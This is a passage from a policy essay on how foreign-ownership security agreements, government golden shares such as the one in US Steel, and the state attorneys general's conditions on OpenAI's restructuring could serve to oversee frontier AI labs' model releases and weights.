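| Proxy agreement | Effective ownership or control | Usually three proxy holders and the directors they elect | The investor, for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with an agency-approved replacement | Only what the proxy holders may lawfully share |
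| Voting trust | Effective ownership or control | Trustees and the directors they elect | Much as under a proxy agreement | Much as under a proxy agreement |

In a board resolution, the directors identify the foreign stockholders and certify that those stockholders will have no access to classified information and no position from which to influence classified work. The resolution does not add anyone to the board.

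Under a security control agreement or a special security agreement, the investor can still take part in running the business through its representatives on the board, known as inside directors. Inside directors cannot hold a clearance or chair the board. They may not learn classified information even when it is essential for understanding the company's business risks, so directors on the same board vote with different information. The investor cannot get around this by nominating a trusted former official who already has a clearance.

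A special security agreement also limits the work a company can do. Before the company can see "proscribed" information, which includes top secret material and nuclear weapons data, the agency must find that this access serves the national interest. For some categories, another agency must agree. *Department of Defense* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a newer exemption for certain companies in the National Technology and Industrial Base, a group that includes firms from close American allies.

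A proxy agreement avoids these limits because it takes away nearly all the investor's control. The investor still owns the shares, but proxy holders vote them. The proxy holders are cleared US citizens approved by the agency. The agency's *Comparison* of the two agreements lists the few decisions that still need the investor's approval, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of a substantial part of the company. The investor cannot make routine business visits, and even purely social contacts require a written report. When a proxy holder leaves, the others choose the successor, and the investor can veto at most three candidates.

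In a voting trust, the investor goes further and transfers legal title in the company to approved trustees. Voting trusts were once common, partly for tax reasons that no longer apply, but Verstein found that they had almost disappeared.

A failed sale in 1992 suggests how much the choice between these instruments can matter to an investor. Thomson-CSF, majority-owned by the French government, offered $450 million for the missile division of the bankrupt American company LTV. It expected a special security agreement, but the agency pressed for a proxy agreement. Thomson withdrew because it wanted to approve budgets and have a say in the chief executive's pay and retention. The next offer was $385 million. Verstein treats the $65 million difference as a rough measure of the cost of losing control, though he notes that a buyer hoping to steal secrets might also have bid more.

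### The outside director

An outside director is a private citizen paid by the company. The company's investors nominate a candidate and the agency accepts or refuses, so strictly speaking the government approves the director but does not appoint them. The candidate must be a US citizen living in the United States, qualify for the same level of clearance as the company, and have had no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. The agency denies ever suggesting names. Companies tend to nominate retired admirals and intelligence chiefs because they expect the agency to accept such candidates.

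Verstein obtained a template agreement from 2015 under which outside directors may perform their duties only "in a manner believed to be in the U.S. national interest". This requirement is meant to override the fiduciary duties that state law would otherwise impose. Taken literally, it would require a director to vote for a trivial security improvement even at enormous cost to the company. It is uncertain whether a court would accept the override.

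Elsewhere the agency has described the role more mildly. *FOCI Outside Directors, Proxy Holders, and Voting Trustees*, published under the agency's former name, Defense Security Service, asked directors to serve the company's best interests in a way consistent with national security. *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018), also from the Service, reminded boards of their fiduciary duties to shareholders and told them to be ready to "serve multiple masters". An outside director who had to choose between the company's profits and national security would get different instructions from these documents.

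To remove an outside director, the company needs the agency's consent and an approved successor. An emergency exception covers illegal conduct or possible damage to the company. One former senior official told Verstein that a company would have to make its case in writing, preferably with evidence as strong as proof that the director never came to meetings. The official could not recall any removals in five years.

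This protection stops investors from dismissing a director for guarding secrets, but it also protects directors who are bad at the job. Verstein's interviewees described a retired senior officer who could not use a laptop and another whose jargon only his long-time assistant could translate. One interviewee advised companies to treat a proxy holder's nomination as a lifetime appointment.

### The Government Security Committee

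Outside directors do most of their security work through the Government Security Committee, a permanent committee of the board. Part 117 of title 32 in the eCFR, the current operating manual for contractors, requires this committee under every instrument except a board resolution. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, together with any company officers on the board who have clearances.

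The committee must ensure that the company protects classified information and that violations are promptly investigated and reported. The company's facility security officer, an employee who manages security day to day, advises the committee and attends its meetings. Management chooses this officer, but the committee's chair must approve the choice. The officer can tell directors who visit a few times a year what is happening inside the company.

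The chair sends the agency an annual report on every known breach, changes in key managers, and planned mergers or reorganisations. The agency meets the committee at least once a year to discuss problems and adjust the controls. It can also require supplementary plans, which are easier to change than the main agreement. One limits what employees and visitors who are not US citizens can see. Another separates the company's networks and email from those of its foreign parent.

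### Costs and results

Verstein's article is the main independent study of the programme. He made freedom-of-information requests, searched the National Archives, and interviewed officials, lawyers, consultants and directors. The government refused to give him a list of the companies or their directors, saying that spies and terrorists could use it. He calls his findings tentative, and some of the most striking rest on a single interview.

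He found 393 companies with outside directors or proxy holders in the agency's figures. At 317 of them, at least one inside director represented the foreign investor. At the other 76, proxy holders had taken over the investor's votes. Approved members held most or all of the board seats at 87% of the companies. These figures leave out companies that needed only a board resolution.

Keeping classified and other work apart can be expensive. A director of a $2 billion company told Verstein that it had spent $30 million to prevent one unclassified contract from indirectly compromising its classified ones. A senior agency official replied that breaking the rules would have cost the company $2 billion. Verstein thinks the government often pays for such measures, because many defence contracts reimburse a company's costs and add a profit.

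He also worries that the programme supplies retirement income to the officials who run it. Many outside directors once worked for the agency. Most earned a five-figure fee, but some received $200,000, and some sat on ten or more boards. The investor chooses the first candidates, so a director who wants more seats has a reason not to seem difficult. Government auditors reported in 1996 that one company had hired a proxy holder as its chief executive, at almost six times his proxy holder's fee. He kept both positions after the agency found out.

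The evidence on security is mixed. About 19% of the companies under FOCI mitigation received a "commendable" inspection rating in 2014, compared with 17% of all cleared facilities in 2012. But in a 2011 Pentagon report, 1.7% of companies under FOCI had poor ratings, compared with 0.7% of others. Neither comparison shows whether the approved directors made a difference, because the agency watches these companies more closely than others, and companies with strong security may be the most willing to accept the arrangement.

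There have also been clear failures. BAE Systems, a British-owned contractor on the F-35 fighter, withheld security audits from the government for two years by wrongly claiming that they were legally privileged, even though its agreement required frequent disclosures to the agency.

Verstein also sees benefits in the programme. It lets the government buy good technology from foreign-owned companies it would otherwise have to avoid, gives it influence and information at board level, and prepares people to run important companies in an emergency. He recommends using the model less often but making more kinds of company eligible for it. He would drop it for foreign-owned companies with a long record of compliance, and refuse contracts to those too risky to trust. He would make it available for American companies with heavy foreign exposure, such as Boeing, and perhaps for large banks, whose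 stockholders may gain from risks that the public bears.

That argument could apply to a frontier lab with no foreign investors, since its stockholders may also profit from a release that puts other people at risk. But the current FOCI rules do not cover such a lab, and Verstein warns that replacing stockholder control is expensive and can enrich managers and officials.

### Changes since 2018

The agency has since tried to address some of the weaknesses Verstein described. In its August 2018 paper on FOCI boards, it said it expected to reject most nominees who sat on more than three other boards. It also planned to seek a balance of business, technical and security skills on each board, require regular evaluations, and withdraw approval from directors who failed in their security role. Part 117 now lets the agency consider how many boards a nominee sits on, but it sets no limit.

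The rules are also easier to find. The Department of Defense (2014) issued the first detailed regulation on FOCI mitigation, and its *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) made the whole security manual a regulation. Companies and the agency still negotiate the individual agreements.

The largest change would extend the system to unclassified work. A rule proposed in May (Federal Register, 2026) would require bidders for defence contracts worth more than $5 million to disclose their owners and foreign ties. If the Pentagon found a risk that could be reduced, the winning bidder would have 90 days after the award to put measures in place. The Pentagon estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies. The law firm Pillsbury expects the number subject to FOCI requirements each year to rise from about 2,000 to more than 40,000.

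The proposal exempts commercial products and services unless a senior official decides that a contract poses a security risk. A lab that sold the Pentagon ordinary access to a commercial model would probably be exempt at first, but the official could bring it under the rule without a new law.

### A frontier lab with foreign investors

Several frontier labs do the kind of work that could lead to FOCI mitigation. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of documents that its reporters obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototype AI tools for the military. Google, OpenAI and xAI later agreed to put their tools on classified networks. An amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work inside military units.

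The Intercept does not report a FOCI agreement at any of the four companies. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the government keeps the list secret and companies rarely discuss such agreements in public. Verstein searched American securities filings and found only seven companies that clearly mentioned FOCI mitigation.

The security arrangement a lab is likely to need depends on its investors' rights. Suppose a lab with classified contracts sells 12% of its stock to a Japanese technology group and 4% to a Gulf state's sovereign wealth fund. If neither investor can put anyone on the board, a board resolution may be enough, with no government-approved director. If the Japanese group has a right to a seat, the agency would probably ask for a security control agreement, with at least one outside director and a Government Security Committee. The agency would also consider that a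 foreign government owns the Gulf fund, even though the fund's stake is smaller. A special security agreement or a proxy agreement would be needed only if a foreign investor effectively controlled the lab.

The voting arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic make the stronger instruments less likely, because a foreign investor could hold a large stake in either company without being able to elect a director. The investor might have more influence as a lender, a major customer or the owner of a data centre the lab depends on. The agency could then require changes to those contracts without changing the board.

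A lab could also put its classified work in a subsidiary with its own approved directors, as many large contractors do. This separation would be harder for a lab, because its main product is a model that the parent trains. The subsidiary's directors could control who works on the Pentagon's version, but would have no authority over the parent's training runs or commercial releases. The rules might not cover the model's weights unless the government had classified them or placed them under export controls.

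FOCI mitigation would do little about an unsafe model. At a lab under a security control agreement, the Government Security Committee deals with classified information, export controls and the performance of classified contracts. If the lab were about to release a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the commercial release would normally fall outside the committee's responsibilities. But if the Commerce Department had placed the model under an export control, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the committee would have to make sure that the lab complied.

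If the release were put to the board, the outside director could still object, and the template's reference to the national interest might support a vote against it. But the rules do not require outside directors to understand safety tests, and they give the agency no standard for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Proxy holders would have more power because they could elect directors who would stop the release. But the lab would have proxy holders only if a foreign investor effectively owned or controlled it.

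## Golden shares that give a veto and a board seat

An outside director at a cleared contractor can vote against a dangerous release only if the release reaches the board. A golden share can avoid that problem because its terms can require the government's consent for specific decisions. Britain made these shares popular in the 1980s, using them to stop foreign buyers from taking over the state companies it was selling to the public. The US government took its first golden share, in US Steel, in June 2025.

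### How a golden share is built

The company adds a new class of stock to its charter and issues a single share of it to the government. As with the founders' share at Anthropic, one share carries all the rights of its class, and issuing other stock does not dilute them.

The charter then lists the reserved matters, which are the decisions the company cannot make without the holder's consent. A narrow list might cover only the sale of the company, while a broad one can extend to prices and wages. The holder can refuse consent even when every director and every other stockholder supports the decision. But the holder has no say over anything outside the list and cannot force the company to act.

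Many golden shares also carry the right to appoint a director. The other directors can outvote this person, so the seat is mainly useful for information. Without it, a government might first hear of a factory closure from the newspapers, when it may be too late to use its veto.

The charter also has to specify who may hold the share and for how long. A ban on transfers prevents the government from selling its veto to a competitor of the company. An expiry date can apply to the whole share or only to some of the reserved matters.

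### The US Steel charter

In December 2023, Japan's Nippon Steel offered to buy US Steel for $55 a share, about 40% above the market price. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. CFIUS had warned him that Nippon, which has mills in many countries, might cut American production for its own reasons. Trump had also opposed the sale, but ordered a new review in April and approved the deal in June on conditions. The White House order *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025) keeps Biden's prohibition in force unless the companies sign a national security agreement and continue to comply with it.

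The agreement is confidential, but US Steel had to file its new charter publicly. The charter provides for one share of Class G preferred stock (the G stands for gold). *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel’s Proposed Acquisition* (2025), a client memo from the law firm Cravath, relays media reports that the government cannot sell or transfer the share and gets no economic benefit from it. Article VI of the charter, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces, lists ten matters that need written consent.

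| US Steel needs consent to | Time limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Change its charter | Changes that the national security agreement provides for |
| Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home outside the United States | None |
| Reduce, waive or delay the investments Nippon promised | Depends on the company getting permits quickly |
| Close, idle or sell a plant | Until 18 June 2027 for Granite City and 18 June 2035 for other plants; temporary idling and events beyond its control |
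| Depart from the Treasury and Commerce Departments' recommendations on trade actions | None |
| Make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers | None |
| Charge spot prices that average less than 85% of a published index over six months | None |
| Accept direct financial help from the Japanese government | Loans on commercial terms from Japanese state lenders; research aid in Japan |
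| Cut employees' base salaries | Until 18 June 2030 |
| Make material changes to where it gets raw materials and steel | Changes intended to benefit the company, its operations or its customers |

Some of these terms are easy to apply, since anyone can tell, for example, whether the headquarters is still in Pittsburgh. Others, such as the rule on raw materials, would be hard to enforce against a determined company, because managers can describe almost any change of supplier as intended to benefit the business.

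The terms also vary in how closely they relate to national security. The ban on closing plants directly addresses the fear that Nippon would cut American production. The price floor's link to national security is less clear. If the index averaged $865 a ton over six months, US Steel could not let its own average spot price fall below about $735 without consent, which protects rival steelmakers from a price war. An analyst at S&P Global (2025) thought the floor would change little in practice, because much of the company's steel sells at fixed prices or at prices that already follow an index.

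If US Steel takes a reserved decision without consent, the charter makes the act "null and void". This works well for a merger or the sale of a plant, because a court can treat the transaction as if it never happened, but less well for a physical act such as letting a blast furnace go cold.

Nippon wanted the government's powers to end after three or four years, but officials insisted on a perpetual share, according to The Daily Upside's *US Flexes Golden Share in Nippon Merger With US Steel*. A few of the share's reserved matters do expire.

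### Powers given to Donald Trump by name

While Trump is president, Article VI of US Steel's charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time, it requires the consent of the Treasury and Commerce Departments. A White House statement in the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) said that the share belonged to "whoever the president is", but the charter's wording does not support this. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* identifies the document as the company's fifth amended charter and concludes that the veto belongs to Trump personally.

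Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global that the president's direct role was unique but might not matter much, since the agencies in CFIUS report to the president anyway. The president does have the final say either way, but a department that holds a veto has staff who keep files and stay on after an election, whereas a president acting personally may consult nobody. Techdirt goes further and argues that writing a politician into a company's charter to get a deal approved looks corrupt.

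The charter also bars certain people from acting as Trump's designee. S&P Global reports that they include anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that held US Steel stock and campaigned unsuccessfully in early 2025 to replace the chief executive. Without this clause, Trump could have let someone from Ancora exercise the government's veto.

*Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), dated 20 November 2025, names the officials who would use these powers. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, would exercise the vetoes. David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, would be the "Class G Director". Each appointment lasts as long as the appointee works for the US government, unless Trump directs otherwise.

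The companies had said the government's seat was for an independent director. Shapiro is independent of Nippon, but he works for the same department as the official who holds the veto, and the president can replace him at any time. An outside director in the Pentagon's programme is at least a private citizen who is hard to dismiss.

The letter refers to a sixth version of the charter, so the company had amended it since June. Newsio's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Under Golden Share* (2025) reported that the share would pass to future presidents or their designees. This matches the White House's account but contradicts the June charter. The new version may have changed the rule on succession, or Newsio may have repeated the official description.

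### The veto at Granite City

The government used its leverage less than three months after the sale closed. In early September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would stop in November. The company said it would keep paying them, and a spokesperson told Manufacturing Dive that it would maintain the plant in working order.

Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, and said he would not allow the plant to stop and that Trump would use the golden share. Within days, the Journal reported, the company reversed its decision and said it had found a way to keep the plant processing steel slabs.

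*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an unsigned article in the Harvard Law Review, describes this as an exercise of the veto, while Paoli describes a threat over the phone. The difference matters less than it might seem, because the charter required US Steel to get written consent before idling the plant, and Lutnick had made clear that the company would not get it. US Steel might have been able to argue that it didn't need consent, because the charter exempts temporary idling and the company planned to keep the plant and its workforce ready. Nobody tested that exception, because US Steel gave in before the government had to put anything in writing.

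The board seat seems to have played no part. Trump did not appoint Shapiro until two months later, and Lutnick learned of the plan without his help.

U. S. Steel (2025) announced in December 2025 that it would restart one of Granite City's two blast furnaces, and the furnace was producing steel again by 30 March 2026. U. S. Steel (2026) said it had hired about 400 people for the restart and attributed the decision to customer demand. The company has an interest in presenting the restart as an ordinary business decision, but the charter only forbade it to close or idle the plant and did not require it to restart a furnace, so demand may well be the main reason. The protection for Granite City ends in June 2027, and it will then be easier to tell whether the plant can survive without it.

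The reserved matters have also affected people outside the company. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg Law, reports that the security agreement complicated the United Steelworkers union's contract talks with US Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs. In November 2026 the union reached a tentative contract with US Steel. According to Inside INdiana Business' *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (2026), the company committed to invest $4.5 billion in plants where the union represents the workers.

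The cost of the golden share is hard to measure because Nippon owns all of US Steel's ordinary stock, leaving no share price that could fall. Nippon paid the $55 a share it had offered before anyone proposed a golden share, so American stockholders lost nothing and Nippon bears whatever the vetoes cost. Unlike an ordinary stockholder, the government loses no money if it uses its golden share to keep an unprofitable plant running.

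### How this differs from an ordinary national security agreement

CFIUS often asks for a say in how a company is run. In 2023, about 20% of the deals formally notified to the committee went through with conditions, according to Cravath. If CFIUS is concerned about domestic production, it routinely requires the company to consult the government before closing a plant, and it may reserve rights to intervene. It also frequently requires government-approved directors or officers.

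At US Steel, the government chooses a director itself instead of approving the company's candidate. Cravath also cites reports that the government can approve or reject the company's other two independent directors. The vetoes in Article VI cover a wide range of business decisions, while ordinary agreements limit vetoes to a few matters closely related to the security risk.

The golden share also lets the government act earlier than it could under an ordinary agreement, where it can fine the company or go to court only after a breach. As what Cravath calls an active stockholder, the government can refuse consent before the company acts.

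David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's foreign investment section, told S&P Global that the golden share was "not that different from what CFIUS often does", though he knew of no earlier case in which a company had issued stock to the government or promised capital spending as a security condition. He seems right about most of the individual terms, but the combination is new, and so is leaving them to the judgment of one named politician.

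### What European courts have allowed

European governments kept golden shares in many of the companies they privatised. The European Commission sued several of these governments, arguing that the shares' special rights deterred investors from other member states and so restricted the free movement of capital. The EU Court of Justice agreed, and ruled that a government could keep a golden share only if it protected a serious public interest and went no further than necessary.

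On 4 June 2002 the European Court of Justice decided cases against Portugal, France and Belgium. The French and Belgian cases show the limits of what it would allow. France held a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, and investors needed the economics minister's approval each time their stake was to pass a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company. The court accepted that France had a legitimate interest in securing its oil supply in a crisis. But it ruled against France because the rules gave no criteria for the minister's decision, and investors could not tell in advance when the minister would refuse.

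Belgium's golden shares, in the pipeline company SNTC and the gas company Distrigaz, also protected energy supplies. The companies had to notify the energy minister before selling certain strategic assets, such as pipelines, or changing their use. The minister could object if the plan threatened the national interest in energy. The government could also appoint two representatives to each board, and they could ask the minister to annul a decision that went against energy policy.

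The court upheld this arrangement for several reasons:

- the companies could go ahead unless the minister objected, and the minister had strict deadlines;
- the power covered specific assets and energy policy decisions, not investment in general;
- the minister had to give formal reasons, which a court could review.

A year later, Britain lost a case over BAA, which ran its largest airports. The company's articles stopped any investor from holding more than 15% of the votes and required the government's consent to sell an airport. The British government argued that these were ordinary provisions of company law, which investors were free to accept or reject. The court disagreed because no ordinary stockholder had put them in the articles.

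Britain still has special shares in two defence companies, BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce. The BAE share protects clauses in the company's articles that limit any foreign holding to 15% of the votes and require a British chief executive and a mostly British board. The Rolls-Royce share has similar nationality rules and also lets the government block the sale of strategic parts of the business. The main purpose of both shares is to prevent foreign control, usually without the government having to act. Neither gives ministers a say over prices or wages.

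These European rulings have no force in the United States, where a challenge would depend on the CFIUS statute and the Constitution, but they are still useful for judging a draft. US Steel's charter does well by the Belgian standard in listing specific plants and dates. But it sets no deadline for the government to answer a request and does not require it to give reasons. US Steel cannot proceed without an answer, whereas the Belgian company could proceed if the minister did not respond.

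### China's special management shares

China, by contrast, has used small stakes to supervise what private companies publish. In 2013 the Communist Party called for experiments with "special management shares" in media companies, and officials later extended the idea to private internet platforms. The state usually buys about 1% of a company's Chinese operating unit and gets a seat on that unit's board.

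The best-known case is ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of a ByteDance unit that held important Chinese licences and appointed one of the unit's three directors, an official from the internet regulator. A state-backed fund took a similar stake in a media unit of Alibaba in early 2023. Both groups are now leading AI developers, but the state acquired these stakes to oversee news and video, and neither stake was in the group's parent company.

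Techdirt notes that TikTok has defended itself by suggesting that the state's rights apply only to the Douyin subsidiary, not to ByteDance as a whole or to TikTok abroad. This may be correct under company law. But a director at a subsidiary can still influence the parent if the parent depends on the subsidiary's licences, and the Chinese government has many other ways to pressure ByteDance.

It is hard to say how much the 1% stakes add, because the regulator can hold up a release without a share or a director. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. With a board seat, officials may learn about plans earlier and have a regular place to raise objections, but the company probably listens because of the regulator's other powers.

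American politicians had treated golden shares as a mark of state control. Techdirt notes that months before the US Steel deal, Senator Lindsey Graham promised a bill to delist companies with Chinese golden shares from American stock exchanges.

### The argument over discretion

*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* defends the golden share as a flexible tool. A traditional CFIUS agreement typically sets fixed rules about what a company may do, and if conditions change, those rules can force the company into a decision that no longer makes sense for anyone. With a golden share, the company can explain its plan and try to persuade the government not to use the veto. According to the article, the share also makes the company something like the government's agent, obliged to put the national interest first when the veto applies.

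The article accepts that golden shares may rarely be the right solution. If a deal is very dangerous, continuing discussions with the company may not make it safe, and the government should block it. If a deal carries little risk, the prospect of permanent government involvement may scare off a useful investor. The article also notes that CFIUS can take a golden share only with the company's consent, though US Steel would have lost the deal if it had refused.

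Granite City offers some support for this defence. A phone call settled the matter in days, and the company kept enough freedom to work out how to keep the plant open. But the same flexibility meant workers and investors could not predict what the government would accept. The EU court rejected the French golden share for this reason.

R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes any government stake in AI companies, citing three European cases. At Airbus, it argues, the governments behind the company distributed work for political reasons, which contributed to delays of more than two years on the A380 airliner and an initial loss of $7 billion. The leaders of France and Germany then negotiated over whose workers would lose their jobs. In 2015 the French state spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault from 15% to almost 20%, to defeat the board's plan to keep one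 vote per share. R Street also blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's holding in Deutsche Telekom, saying the company protected its copper network instead of building a better one.

The governments in these cases owned ordinary stock, not golden shares in the strict sense, so the cases are limited evidence about golden shares. R Street's explanation for Deutsche Telekom is partly that the company protected its existing revenue with the state's backing, but a golden share gives the government no financial interest in that revenue. At Renault, the state bought extra votes to win a particular fight, which it could not have done with a golden share that carried a fixed list of vetoes. R Street also acknowledges that Airbus became a successful competitor to Boeing.

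The cases better support the more modest claim that governments will protect jobs and their own influence with whatever rights they have, even rights they acquired for another reason. Granite City fits this pattern, and it did involve a golden share. Scott Lincicome, a trade expert whom Techdirt quotes, says the American military gets none of its steel from US Steel, which makes it harder to see the plant as a matter of defence.

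R Street also argues that a veto over a steel company can waste money, but a government with a veto over an AI company might use it to influence what the company's models tell people. A golden share does not inherently prevent this, so any protection depends on which matters require the holder's consent and what the holder must show before refusing it.

### Reserved matters for a frontier lab

A golden share in a lab would need a much shorter list of vetoes than US Steel's. The outline below covers decisions that could cause serious harm outside the company and would be hard to reverse.

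| Reserved matter | Needs consent | Does not need consent |
|---|---|---|
| Moving model weights | Copying a covered model's full weights abroad, or giving them to anyone outside the company, including by publishing them | Serving foreign customers from computers in the United States |
| Releasing a high-risk model | Giving customers a model that tests place at or above a listed level of risk, for example in biology or cyberattacks | Releasing other models; withdrawing or restricting a model |
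| Change of control | A merger, a sale of most of the business, or a change in who elects a majority of directors | Fundraising and share sales that leave control unchanged |
| Weakening the tests | Raising a risk threshold or dropping a test that decides whether a release needs consent | Stricter thresholds and additional tests |
| Changing these terms | Amending the golden share, or avoiding it through a merger or by moving work to an affiliate | Other changes to the charter |

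The rules on weights and on releases should measure risk differently. When customers use a model on the lab's own servers, the lab can block dangerous requests and watch for misuse, but someone with a copy of the weights can remove most of these protections. A model should therefore count as "covered" based on what it can do without safeguards, while the release rule can take safeguards into account.

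The release threshold is the hardest part to draft. The charter could adopt the lab's own policy, which its staff already understand, but a veto triggered by OpenAI's "Cyber Critical" level would not have covered GPT-5.6, which the government wanted to delay. A lower threshold would cover more releases, including many that turn out to be harmless, and would give officials more opportunities to interfere. The lab would also have a reason to score its models just below the threshold. The charter could reduce this problem by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, run its own tests before release, and by using whichever result is more worrying.

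A veto over "release" would also leave out internal use, since a lab may use a powerful model in its own research for months before any customer sees it. Requiring consent for internal use would involve the government in everyday technical work, so a right to be notified and see test results might be a better compromise at that stage.

The veto should not cover prices, pay, hiring, the choice of customers, the opinions a model expresses or the company's ordinary content rules. US Steel's charter shows how easily a security agreement can acquire commercial terms. A clause barring the holder from refusing consent for reasons outside the listed risks would make it harder to trade approval of a merger for, say, the removal of a restriction on military use.

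The Belgian procedure could be adapted to each kind of decision. For a model release, the lab would send the test results and its planned safeguards, and could proceed unless the government objected in writing within perhaps 15 working days. For moving weights abroad, silence could mean refusal, because a delay usually does less harm there and a mistake may be permanent. A court would have to be able to see secret evidence in private and review an objection quickly, since a year-long review would be of little use to a company whose model is out of date in six months.

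An office with technical staff should hold the golden share, no matter who is president. The charter could also borrow US Steel's list of people who may not act for the government, and exclude anyone with a financial interest in a competing lab. The lab should have to notify that office directly of a planned release. A government-appointed director would be more useful for learning about mergers and changes to the safety policy than about planned releases.

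A time limit would make the government reconsider the arrangement. The golden share might lapse after five years unless Congress renewed it, and the lab and the government could agree to revise the risk thresholds every year. Permanent thresholds would be worse than permanent rules about a steel plant, because nobody knows which AI tests will still be informative in 2030.

US Steel's "null and void" clause would protect the government well against a forbidden merger, because a court could undo the merger. It would do almost nothing about published weights, because declaring the release void would not get back the copies people had already downloaded. The lab's charter would need to require notice well before any transfer, and the lab would have to accept that the government could get an emergency court order to stop one.

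Getting a lab to adopt such a charter would also be difficult. If the lab had a foreign investor, CFIUS could probably obtain the terms on weights and change of control, but not the veto over American releases. The people who already control the lab would also have to agree to amend the charter, unless Congress overrode them. At Anthropic, that would probably mean the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, it would mean the Foundation, whose safety committee can already halt a release. A golden share there would give a second body the power to block a risky model.

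## Conditions set by state attorneys general at OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware hold no shares in OpenAI and appoint none of its directors, but in October 2025 they obtained 20 commitments about OpenAI's governance, including who chooses its directors and which committee can stop a release. They could do this because they supervise charities, and the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI wanted to restructure its business.

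### Why OpenAI needed their agreement

A charity has no stockholders to sue its directors if they misuse its assets, and the people it is meant to help are often too numerous to sue. State law gives that job to the attorney general. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". California's law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there, so that state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority.

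Jennings opened her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become an ordinary public benefit corporation. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, the new company would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have funded projects in health care, education and science. Former employees, charities and labour leaders urged the two attorneys general to intervene. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Lawfare reported that OpenAI attributed the decision partly to hearing from civic leaders. Ten days later, however, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that one group's petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

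Either attorney general could still have sued to stop the revised plan. OpenAI therefore wanted both to state that they did not object, and both set conditions for doing so.

The attorneys general gave up some authority in return. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain argued that they could already enforce the mission across the whole business, because the nonprofit managed it and the for-profit subsidiary had agreed by contract to put the mission first. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, no longer manages the business. The attorneys general can supervise how the Foundation chooses directors and handles safety, but they have less authority over OpenAI's other commercial decisions.

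### What OpenAI agreed to

Most of the conditions appear in both states' documents. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the fuller public text. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed it on 27 October, a day before Jennings announced her terms.

#### The Foundation's control

Under the memorandum, the Foundation keeps its sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and its power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, or, in most cases, create new stock with the right to vote on directors. These rights come with a special class of stock, Class N (unrelated to Anthropic's Class N), and last only as long as the Foundation keeps that stock. The Foundation's board decides whether to give it up.

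Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the company's charter also lets stockholders remove a director with two-thirds of their votes, though stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Because the Foundation holds 26% of the stock, the other stockholders would need about 90% of their own votes to remove a director it supported. If new share sales reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, they would need about 78%.

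#### Safety decisions

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, instead of balancing interests as they usually would. If delaying a risky model would cost the company $1 billion in sales, they may not count that loss as a reason to release it. They could still argue that people would benefit from getting the model sooner, because spreading the benefits of AI is part of the mission. Not For Private Gain faults the rule for not explicitly covering other subjects on which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

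The Safety and Security Committee must remain a committee of the Foundation and keeps its power to halt a release. It also oversees safety practices while models are in development and can require the company to reduce a risk.

California's memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right would be stronger than a power to halt, because the company could not act until the committee agreed. But the memorandum requires this right to match OpenAI's earlier practice, which left release decisions to the chief executive unless the committee intervened. A September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's authority in detail, but it was still unpublished when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal. OpenAI must give the new contract to the attorney general but does not have to publish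 it.

The committee also depends on the company for information. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all meetings of the company's board and board committees, and receives the same papers as the directors. The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. These terms are generous, but a part-time committee still needs people who can use the access. Not For Private Gain asked for full-time staff and outside experts, but neither state required them.

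### Directors who sit on both boards

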